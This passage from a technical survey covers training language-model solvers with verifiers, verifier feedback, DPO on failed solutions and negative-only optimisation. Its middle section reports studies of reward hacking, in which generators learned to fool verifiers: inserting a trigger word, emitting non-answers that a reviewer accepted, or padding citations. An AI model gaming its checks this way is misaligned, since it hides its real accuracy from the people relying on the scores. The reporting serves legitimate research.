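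Dense rewards also have to be accurate. In *RL Tango*'s word-puzzle experiment, a generator with a frozen verifier ended up worse than one with no verifier. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) also found that freezing the verifier lowered the generator's results on all five benchmarks. The frozen verifier made more and more mistakes as the generator changed.

When there is no answer key, as with the proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the verifier supplies nearly the whole reward, so its quality matters more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close to testing this directly. It trained a generator on medical and scientific questions, using a verifier to check each response against a list of criteria. One verifier agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76% to 82% of judgements, and the other on 92%. With the weaker verifier, the generator's score peaked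 at 0.293 after 200 steps. With the stronger one, the score was still rising when training ended, at 0.316. The better verifier produced a better generator here, though the difference is modest for such a large gap in accuracy.

### Feedback from a verifier that has seen the solution

A score indicates that a solution is wrong but not what to change. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) trains a verifier to write useful criticism. The generator writes a solution, the verifier accepts or rejects it and explains why, and the generator revises it if it was rejected. This repeats until the verifier accepts a solution or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

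Outcome labels can train a verifier's verdict but not its explanation. Finding a mistake is much easier with a correct solution to compare against, so Wu and Raghunathan train the explanation by using one model as both teacher and student. Both roles see the problem and the attempt, but only the teacher sees a reference solution.

1. The generator attempts the training problems.
2. The student writes a verdict and feedback on each attempt.
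3. At every token, the training compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to possible next tokens.
4. The student's weights change to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. A second part of the training rewards the student when its verdict agrees with the answer check.

The student thus learns to write what it would have written if it had seen the reference solution, so it no longer needs one to judge new problems.

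Training the student on its own text matters. Wu and Raghunathan also trained a verifier to imitate feedback written by the teacher, and it brought no gain. They suspect that such a verifier goes wrong once its wording differs from anything in the teacher's examples. Training on the verdict alone helped only a little, as did a reward from GPT-5.2 for feedback quality, modelled on the meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

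In one of their examples, a sequence starts with the numbers 1 to 2,020, and every later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it. The task is to find the limit, rounded down. The generator took the plain average of the starting numbers and answered 1,010. The untrained verifier accepted this answer. The trained verifier rejected it, with the explanation that the limit isn't the average of the first 2,020 terms. Later starting terms count for more because they stay in the running average longer, so the correct answer is 1,347.

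The feedback isn't always sound. In another problem, a watch loses two and a half minutes a day, and the generator treated the 140 hours that pass on the watch as 140 true hours. The trained verifier rightly rejected the solution, but it first called the figure of 140 hours incorrect and then arrived at 140 hours itself.

Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verdicts with true labels to measure the value of the feedback separately. On hard problems, the untrained verifier's feedback raised final accuracy by 5.2 points compared with only stating that the solution seemed wrong. The trained verifier's feedback added another 3.2 points.

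At this stage the generator hasn't changed, but the loop can make up for a smaller model. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 generator with a trained verifier of the same size solved 27.4% of one set of hard problems after 20 rounds, compared with 20.6% with an untrained verifier. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 17.8% in a single attempt, but it used far less computation, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller system is more efficient.

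### Training the generator with feedback

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator inside the loop, starting with one that had stopped improving under RLVR. The generator writes a solution, reads the verifier's feedback and revises, and its reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. The verifier is frozen. Its judgement is not part of the reward, so the generator gains nothing by getting the verifier to accept a wrong answer.

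They tested the generator on two sets of about 150 problems each. The original Qwen3-8B had solved the "hard" problems in fewer than 20% of its attempts and the "hardest" ones in none of 32 attempts. The table gives pass@1 (%) on the first attempt, before any feedback.

| Generator | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| After RLVR | 10.7 | 36.7 |
| After further training with feedback | 14.7 | 47.7 |

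The same amount of further training by ordinary RLVR brought no gain. It is surprising that the first attempt improved at all, because the reward depends on the last version, and the generator could have learned to write a poor first attempt and rely on the verifier to correct it.

A likely reason is that feedback lets the generator learn from problems it otherwise never solves. If every solution in a group fails, they all have the same reward, and the generator learns nothing from them under GRPO. With a success rate of 1%, a group of eight has only an 8% chance of containing at least one correct solution. If feedback raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 34%. The generator can then learn from the successful revision, and some of what it learns evidently carries over to first attempts.

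This explanation doesn't require an especially good verifier, and one of Wu and Raghunathan's further experiments suggests that the first attempt doesn't need one. They repeated the training with the generator criticising its own solutions in place of the trained verifier. They also tried using the reference solutions differently, by giving the generator the first half of one and having it continue. The table gives the average over both sets of problems, in percent.

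| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR only | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Starting from half a reference solution | 29.1 | 38.5 |
| Feedback from the generator itself | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| Feedback from the trained verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 |

Training the generator with feedback from the trained verifier raises its first-attempt accuracy by 7.5 points, but training it with its own feedback raises accuracy by 6.1. With about 300 test problems, the 1.4-point difference could be due to chance. Most of the generator's improvement therefore comes from practising revision rather than from a better verifier.

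After 20 rounds, the trained verifier's advantage grows to 3.9 points. But the last column measures the generator and verifier together, because each system uses its own verifier during the test. Better feedback at test time could therefore explain the whole difference. Testing both generators with the same verifier would show whether one generator is better.

The loop also depends on whether the generator can use feedback. Wu and Raghunathan compared revising a solution with sampling new ones and letting the verifier choose, using the same number of solutions for each method. Revising worked better for the original generator and the one trained with feedback, but sampling worked better for the one trained only by RLVR, which had not been trained to revise. The trained verifier helped with both methods for all three generators.

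All of this comes from one round of training with an 8-billion-parameter model. Wu and Raghunathan suggest repeating the cycle, with the better generator supplying harder mistakes for the next verifier, but they haven't tested it.

### Generators that learn to please the verifier

Training a generator against a verifier's score can raise the score without improving the solutions, which is called reward hacking. The danger depends less on how often the verifier is wrong than on whether the generator can learn to produce incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

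Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction a of the wrong solutions and rejects a fraction b of the correct ones, at random. A correct solution then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference, which the generator learns from, is

J = 1 − a − b

If both rates are 20%, J is 0.6, so the signal is weaker but still favors correct solutions. In one experiment that *Checking the Checkers* describes, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was less robust and collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions.

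Errors that follow a pattern are much more dangerous than random ones. In another experiment, the checker worked properly except that it accepted any response containing a certain word. The generator learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. It didn't learn to exploit a similar flaw that took effect only half the time, because doing so brought too little reward compared with solving the problem.

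Verifiers have such flaws even when no one plants them. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter generator with a rule-based checker and had a small language model review the answers the rules rejected. The reviewing model had the reference answer, so its task was easier than that of most verifiers described so far. They tried one such model as it was and a version they had fine-tuned for the task.

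Fine-tuning made the reviewer better at judging a fixed set of answers but worse as a source of reward. The share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct rose from 68% to 73%.

| Source of reward | Best average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules and untrained reviewer | 57.3 |
| Rules and fine-tuned reviewer | 55.6 |

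After about 450 training iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned reviewer rose sharply, but scores from GPT-4o, used as an independent judge, did not. The generator had learned to produce certain outputs that the reviewer accepted even though they contained no real answer, and its accuracy eventually collapsed. When the team tested the untrained reviewer directly on such outputs, it also accepted many of them. The team suspects that its generator wasn't strong enough to find the ones that the untrained reviewer would accept.

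Hard negatives may not help much against this kind of failure. A verifier trained only on real attempts, however convincing, may have had no examples of outputs that aren't attempts at all. Such outputs are very easy negatives, but they rarely occur at test time, so a verifier can be excellent for best-of-k selection and still accept them. As in text retrieval, a model can become unreliable on easy negatives missing from its training data.

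Huang and colleagues found that verifiers that give a verdict directly were much harder to fool than those that reason in writing first. When they trained a generator with one of the direct verifiers, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement throughout training. The ranking is usually the opposite for best-of-k, where written reasoning tends to make verifiers more accurate. The advantage may not hold for harder tasks, since a verifier that can see the reference answer has less need to reason.

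A generator can also exploit a verifier that checks the right property incompletely. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter generator against deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier scored every output in the background. One weakened verifier checked that a response cited enough but didn't penalise excess citations. The generator padded its responses with extra citations, and in every repetition its true score was lower than when it was trained against the exact verifier.

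Repeated feedback and revision can cause a milder version of this problem, even when no weights change. The generator keeps revising until the verifier accepts, which favours solutions that the verifier wrongly accepts. Wu and Raghunathan saw an untrained verifier's scores rise from round to round while accuracy did not change. When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by the trained verifier were three to five times as likely to be correct.

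### Keeping the verifier up to date

The obvious defence is to retrain the verifier on the generator's latest outputs, since these include whatever the generator has learned to exploit. But *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that judging verifiers only on the latest outputs can rank a worse verifier above a better one.

Their argument concerns a verifier that checks one of two things that must both be right. For the Andy problem, suppose a solution needs correct arithmetic and a correct reading of the walk, and the verifier's job is to check the arithmetic. Let q be the share of wrong solutions whose arithmetic is fine. The chance that the verifier scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one is

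(1 − q) · A_own + q · A_cross

A_own is this chance when the wrong solution has an arithmetic error, and A_cross is the same chance when its only error is a misreading. As the generator masters arithmetic, q approaches 1, and the test hardly measures whether the verifier can check arithmetic.

Suppose q is 0.9. A perfect arithmetic checker that can't detect misreadings has A_own = 1 and A_cross = 0.5, for a total of 0.55. A poor arithmetic checker with A_own = 0.6 and A_cross = 0.7 scores higher, at 0.69. A developer who chose the second checker would have a verifier that lets arithmetic errors through, and training the generator against it could bring those errors back.

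Cieślak and Łubiński found such damage in an experiment with heart recordings, and it carried over to a generator that the verifier hadn't seen. Keeping older kinds of failure in the test prevented the damage. V-STaR has this protection in training, because its verifier trains on the failures from every round, not just the last.

### A verifier that helps on one task and hurts on another

A verifier can also give a generator a bad training signal when the generator isn't exploiting it. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) used no answer key to train models that answer questions about images. The generator wrote four answers to each question, and one of Google's Gemini models scored them. Lin then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and trained the generator on these pairs with DPO.

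On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, the method raised accuracy by 9.6 points on the questions used for training and by 8.0 points on 300 others. On MMMU, which covers many university subjects, Lin tried six combinations of generator and verifier. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.52 points on the training questions but fell by 1.42 points on 200 held-out questions.

The verifier's mistakes only partly explain the drop. Lin also trained the generators on pairs ordered by the true answers, which raised held-out accuracy by just 0.80 points. Even a perfect verifier would therefore have helped little on MMMU with this method, and the actual verifier's mistakes account for only about 2.2 points. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because all six combinations used the same 200 held-out questions.

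The pairs themselves were poor. For one combination, the preferred answer was correct in only 41% of the pairs, partly because all four answers were often wrong. In 12% of the pairs, the verifier preferred a wrong answer to a correct one. At the start of training, a reversed pair like this pushes the generator in exactly the opposite direction from the correct pair. Its weight grows as the generator comes to favour the correct answer, and at a margin of 2 it is e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the same pair in the right order.

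To fix this, Lin keeps a pair only if the verifier gives the preferred answer a score of at least 0.9. For the same combination, this raised the share of correct preferred answers from 41% to 64% and cut the share of reversed pairs from 12% to 4.6%. Held-out accuracy was higher than without the filter in all six combinations, and the average change from the original models rose from −1.42 to +0.98 points.

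Keeping the pairs with the largest gap between the two scores made the preferred answers slightly less accurate. A large gap may only mean that the other answer was terrible, so the preferred answer can still be wrong. The pairs that a verifier separates most clearly therefore aren't necessarily the safest for a generator to learn from.

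## Can failed solutions improve the solver without a separate verifier?

V-STaR needs two models at test time, one to write solutions and one to rank them. A generator that learned directly from its own failures could answer each problem in one attempt.

Ordinary RLVR already learns from failed solutions to some extent, because GRPO makes solutions with below-average rewards less likely. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of solutions, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a share p of the group is correct, each correct solution gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). On a problem the generator solves in 12 of 16 attempts, each failure gets −1.7. On one it solves once in 16 attempts, each failure gets only −0.26. Each failure therefore counts most on problems the generator usually solves,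 as it does in V-STaR's pairs.

### A verifier that forgets how to solve

DPO is the obvious way to get more out of failed solutions, but it can make a model worse at writing solutions itself. V-STaR's verifier, which is trained with DPO, is still a language model, so it can write solutions as well as score them. Hosseini and colleagues tracked both abilities on GSM8K during training, with three values of β. Best-of-64 accuracy rose, but the verifier's own pass@1 began to fall after a small number of updates.

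A verifier trained with DPO can learn to rank a correct solution above a wrong one while becoming less likely to write the correct one, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between their scores. Suppose the reference model gives both solutions a log-probability of −20, and after training the correct one is at −25 and the wrong one at −55. With β = 0.1, the margin is 3, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.05. The verifier now ranks the pair correctly, but it is e⁵ ≈ 150 times less likely to write the correct solution. Because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, the probability lost by these two solutions goes to other texts, which may be wrong or make no sense.

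The correct solution probably loses probability because it shares much of its wording with the wrong one, so making the wrong one less likely tends to make the correct one less likely too. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that plain DPO on GSM8K made correct solutions less likely even as the gap between correct and wrong solutions widened, especially when the model had already been fine-tuned on those correct solutions. V-STaR's verifier starts from a similar position, since its reference model was trained on the written solutions.

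### Keeping correct solutions likely

Pang and colleagues' remedy is to add a term to the loss:

L = L_DPO − α · log M(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺|

M is the model in training, |y⁺| is the length of the correct solution in tokens, and α, set to 1, controls the strength of the new term, which is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the correct solution. If the example solution has 50 tokens, the drop in its log-probability from −20 to −25 adds 5/50 = 0.1 to the loss, twice the pair's remaining DPO loss.

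The team trained the 70-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA2. In each round on GSM8K, the model wrote 30 solutions per problem, and the team formed 10 pairs from them. Each round continued training the previous round's model, whereas V-STaR retrains its generator from the base model. The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

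| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the correct solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO with the added term, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with the added term, final round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

The second and fourth rows use the same correct solutions, so comparing them shows what the failures contribute. The gain is 7.9 points on GSM8K and 5.0 on ARC-Challenge, but only 0.9 on MATH, which could be due to chance. Pang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on correct solutions also made the wrong ones more likely, leaving the two almost equally probable, and they suggest this as a reason for the gains.

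New failures also helped. Two rounds of training on GSM8K gave 78.0% accuracy, while one round with twice as many pairs gave 74.8%. The second round also added new correct solutions, so the failures may not account for all of the improvement. By the fourth round, the gain had shrunk to half a point. On ARC-Challenge, the model began to run out of failures, and the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third.

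*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the added term as a setting in TRL, a library for training language models. It calls a model that can discriminate but not generate "useless at inference time". That is true of a generator, but V-STaR's verifier is useful even if it can't generate, because another model writes the solutions.

### Finding the step that matters

The added term protects correct solutions, but DPO still treats the whole of a failed solution as bad. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) reports an objection from earlier work that rejecting a whole solution can also penalise the correct steps before the mistake. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) try to find the step that caused the failure in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*.

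For any unfinished solution, let Q be the probability that the model reaches the right answer by continuing from there. The advantage of a step is the change it makes:

A = Q after the step − Q before the step

Suppose that on the Andy problem the model has a 60% chance of success before it decides how many times to count the school trip. If it counts the trip twice, the chance rises to 95%, so the advantage is +0.35. If it counts the trip once, the chance falls to 5%, so the advantage is −0.55. The subtraction that follows changes the chance of success little in either case. Counting the trip is a critical step, meaning that the model rarely recovers from getting it wrong.

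The method works as follows.

1. Sample eight wrong solutions to each problem.
2. Have the model continue each one from every step, to estimate Q. The team defined success as getting a correct answer from the best of five continuations.
3. Cut the wrong solution off at the first step where Q is lowest.
4. Pair the shortened solution with a correct one and train the generator with DPO.

The method excludes everything after the mistake from training. The negative still includes the correct steps before the mistake, so the method only approximates the theory of Setlur and colleagues, in which the two solutions share their beginning and differ in the next step. The team proves that, for suitably sampled pairs of this kind, DPO has the same optimum as imitating the model's own steps with each step weighted by exp(A/β).

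They tested the method with two 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH. Fine-tuning on a model's own correct solutions worked as well as using twice as many of these synthetic problems. Adding the shortened failures worked as well as using eight times as many problems. Ordinary DPO on whole solutions did no better than fine-tuning, even after they adjusted β.

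An eightfold gain in data produces a much smaller gain in accuracy. In the team's fits, the error rate after fine-tuning falls with the number of problems D roughly as D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH, so eight times as many problems would remove about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The factor of eight also doesn't account for computation. If each wrong solution has six steps and the estimate for each step takes five continuations, eight wrong solutions require 240 continuations per problem.

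### Unlearning steps that only seem to help

Setlur and colleagues argue that training on failed solutions corrects a fault that fine-tuning on right answers introduces. In one of their examples, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents twice that, so she still needs $5. One model solution reaches 5 despite wrongly stating along the way that Betty needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars. Plain fine-tuning on this solution teaches the model to write such a step and continue from it, and on another problem the model may not recover.

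To test the effect of these steps, which the team calls spurious, they inserted steps that usually lead to wrong answers into solutions that still ended correctly. A model fine-tuned on the result did worse than the model that had supplied the solutions, and then training on shortened failed solutions raised accuracy by more than 6%. Even without inserted steps, adding more correct solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it hurt performance.

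Spurious steps have a low Q because the model often fails when it continues from them, and this makes them detectable. The team also looked for such steps in solutions with the right answer, which an outcome label would have marked as positives. They cut these solutions off at the same point and used them as negatives, which further lowered the error on MATH for every amount of data they tried.

The method depends on the model still failing after a spurious step. Setlur and colleagues tested this on a toy task of finding a path through a star-shaped graph, where only the first move from the centre is hard. Training with negatives helped a lot when it started from a model that had been trained briefly or stopped at its best validation score, but it brought no gain over fine-tuning when it started from an over-trained model. The over-trained model had memorised the training paths, so its continuations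 succeeded even after a faulty step, which made the step look sound.

### Choosing harder failures for the generator

Another option is to keep whole solutions but choose the failures more carefully. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* uses a separate checking program that compares each solution with a reference and scores six kinds of error, including missing steps and contradictions. It selects about 10,000 pairs from a pool of about 600,000 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model. The incorrect solution in each pair must be moderately wrong and have a clear flaw in its logic or structure. In one example problem, John buys four $3 notebooks at 10% off and pays with a $20 bill. The incorrect solution correctly calculates the discounted price as $10.80, but then subtracts the undiscounted $12 from $20 to find his change.

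Training three 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models on these selected pairs raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.3 to 3.8 points and MATH accuracy by 1.5 to 1.9. Training on random pairs instead, for the same number of steps, raised GSM8K accuracy by only 0.6 to 0.8 points and lowered MATH accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1.

Harder negatives are only one possible cause of the difference between selected and random pairs. The checker also favours correct solutions with coherent reasoning, so the selected positives were probably better reasoned. In addition, the selected pairs were weighted unequally, while the random pairs had equal weights. This weighting works against the selection, because it favours solutions the model has low confidence in, while the selection favours the opposite.

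*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a dedicated model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, then uses those solutions to improve the generator. It cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers.

### Trusting only the failures

All of these methods still rely on correct solutions. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks where a check can prove a solution wrong but not right. For example, a program that fails a public test is faulty, but one that passes may still fail on other inputs. Of the programs written by the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 that passed the public tests, 21% were wrong on the CodeContests benchmark and 65% on the TACO benchmark. Rewarding every program that passes would therefore reinforce many faulty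 ones.

Their method, NOPO, never rewards a solution. For each rejected solution the loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

Here π is the generator and π_ref is a fixed reference model. Training lowers the solution's probability with strength 2σ(βΔ). This strength starts at 1 and decreases as the solution becomes less likely under the generator than under the reference, reaching 0.24 when βΔ is −2.

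Training against failed solutions lowers their probability but doesn't determine which other solutions become more likely. NOPO therefore multiplies the loss by the share of the group that passed the check. If c of 16 solutions pass, the total initial push against the failures is proportional to c(16 − c), which is greatest when half of them pass and zero when none do. The method did worse in tests without this weight.

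The table gives pass@k in percent on CodeContests for the same Qwen3 model.

| Training | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

NOPO greatly increased the number of problems the generator could solve when given many attempts, but barely improved its success rate on a single attempt. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, pass@1 fell from 26.0% to 25.3% with NOPO, while GRPO raised it to 29.4%. NOPO's pass@k also improved on new problems. Training on CodeContests with NOPO raised average pass@16 on three other programming benchmarks from 23.7% to 29.5%, while training with GRPO lowered it to 23.3%.

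Trusting only failing results suits incomplete tests, but not the rule-based answer checkers common in mathematics. These checkers reject many correct answers, so NOPO would train the generator against correct solutions. Xu and colleagues tested NOPO on olympiad problems, using the generator itself to detect errors. About 96% of its rejections were right, but it rejected only an eighth of the wrong solutions, and pass@16 rose by just 1.6 points.

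### One model that solves and judges

A failure can also teach a generator without becoming something to avoid. Zhang and colleagues place the solution in the prompt and train the model to write a verdict on it. The model learns to produce the word "No", not to lower the probability of the failed solution, which avoids the side effect of DPO. The same model can also learn to solve problems, using the combined loss

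L = L_judge + λ · L_solve

Both parts are ordinary next-token losses, and λ sets how much the solving data count.

Adding correct solutions to the training data improved judging on every task, as similar mixing did for Cobbe and colleagues in 2021, though adding too many made it worse. Learning to write checks also helped the solver: a model trained on both checks and correct solutions had a higher pass@k than one fine-tuned only on correct solutions. The gain was larger on word puzzles, where a program wrote flawless checks for training, than on GSM8K, where a language model wrote them. A higher pass@k doesn't show that the model's first attempts got better.

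In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured performance on single attempts. They trained three Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, rewarding one version of each only for solving problems and another only for judging its own solutions. Each training step for the judging version ran as follows.

1. The model writes eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and a program labels them.
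2. The team discards malformed solutions and problems with no correct solution.
3. They pick 128 solutions, half correct and half wrong, from many different problems.
4. The model judges each one eight times and earns a reward for every verdict that matches the label.

A third version alternated between solving and judging. The table gives average single-attempt accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

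| Model size | Solving only | Judging only | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 |

Training only on judging gave about the same accuracy as training on solving. It also led to shorter solutions, averaging 1,152 tokens for the largest model instead of 4,458. Chen and colleagues think the model had learned to notice when it was probably wrong, so it wrote fewer pointless checks. To test this, they gave the 7-billion-parameter models partial solutions with errors inserted by GPT-4.1. The model trained on judging recovered more often than the untrained model or the one trained on solving.

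Every version trained for 1,000 steps with the same batch size, but they did not all use the same amount of computation. The judging version had to generate 1,024 solutions per step to obtain 128 to judge. If generating an output and training on it each count as one unit, the judging version used about 1.5 times as much computation as the solving version. Its outputs were shorter, which may have offset the extra computation.

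A bigger problem is that the main comparison leaves out the untrained models. For the smallest model, the paper gives majority-vote scores on 500 MATH problems: 52.2% without training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. So the judging version matched the solving version, which had improved little. The hard-negative DPO paper reports 55.3% on MATH for the same untrained model in a single attempt, above the 54.6% of Chen and colleagues' judging version. The test problems and sampling settings differ, but neither kind of training seems to have taught this model much new mathematics.

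The paper also concludes that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to judge solutions, but its results are mixed. When the models judged another model's solutions, practice at solving left the smallest model's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered the middle one's by 4.6 points. It raised the largest one's by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points that model gained from practice at judging.

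### What a separate verifier still offers

The clearest advantage of training the generator is that it takes less computation at test time, because each answer requires only one solution. Best-of-64 with a verifier of the same size takes about 128 times as many operations, assuming that scoring a solution takes as many as generating one. Zhang and colleagues' written checks take even more computation. With 32 candidates and 32 checks of each, one answer takes as much computation as 1,056 solutions if each check is as long as a solution. Using one model to both generate and check solutions saves memory, but it doesn't remove the computation needed for sampling and checking.

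Majority voting can also raise accuracy above that of a single attempt. After four rounds of learning from failures, Pang and colleagues' model solved 81.6% of GSM8K problems in one attempt and 88.7% with a majority vote over 32 attempts. A model's own verdicts on its solutions can add a little more. Chen and colleagues' smallest model trained to judge solutions gained 1.2 points on MATH and 1.4 on OlympiadBench by combining its verdicts with the vote, while the untrained model's verdicts added almost nothing on either.

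Separate models are also easier to train. A verifier trained with DPO can lose its ability to write solutions without harming the generator. When DPO trains the generator itself, it can make correct solutions less probable, which reduces accuracy. On MATH, fine-tuning on correct solutions raised Pang and colleagues' model from 12.5% to 16.8%, but plain DPO then lowered it to 10.5%. Training one model to both solve and judge can also reduce accuracy. When Chen and colleagues mixed the two tasks in every update instead of alternating them, their largest model averaged 37.2%, below the 38.9% from training on solving alone.

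Developers can use the same failures to train both the generator and a verifier. Training would change the generator's mistakes, so the verifier would also need to train on some of the new ones. None of these teams compared the two uses at equal computation, so it remains unclear how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between them.

NOPO, which trains a generator only on failed solutions, outperforms GRPO on CodeContests only when a good verifier selects among the samples. Suppose a verifier closes a fraction f of the gap between pass@1 and pass@16. Best-of-16 accuracy is then 26.9 + 23.6f for the NOPO generator and 37.2 + 6.5f for the GRPO generator. The GRPO generator is therefore more accurate with no verifier, or with one that closes less than about 60% of the gap. Above that point the NOPO generator is more accurate, by about 7 points if the verifier is perfect.
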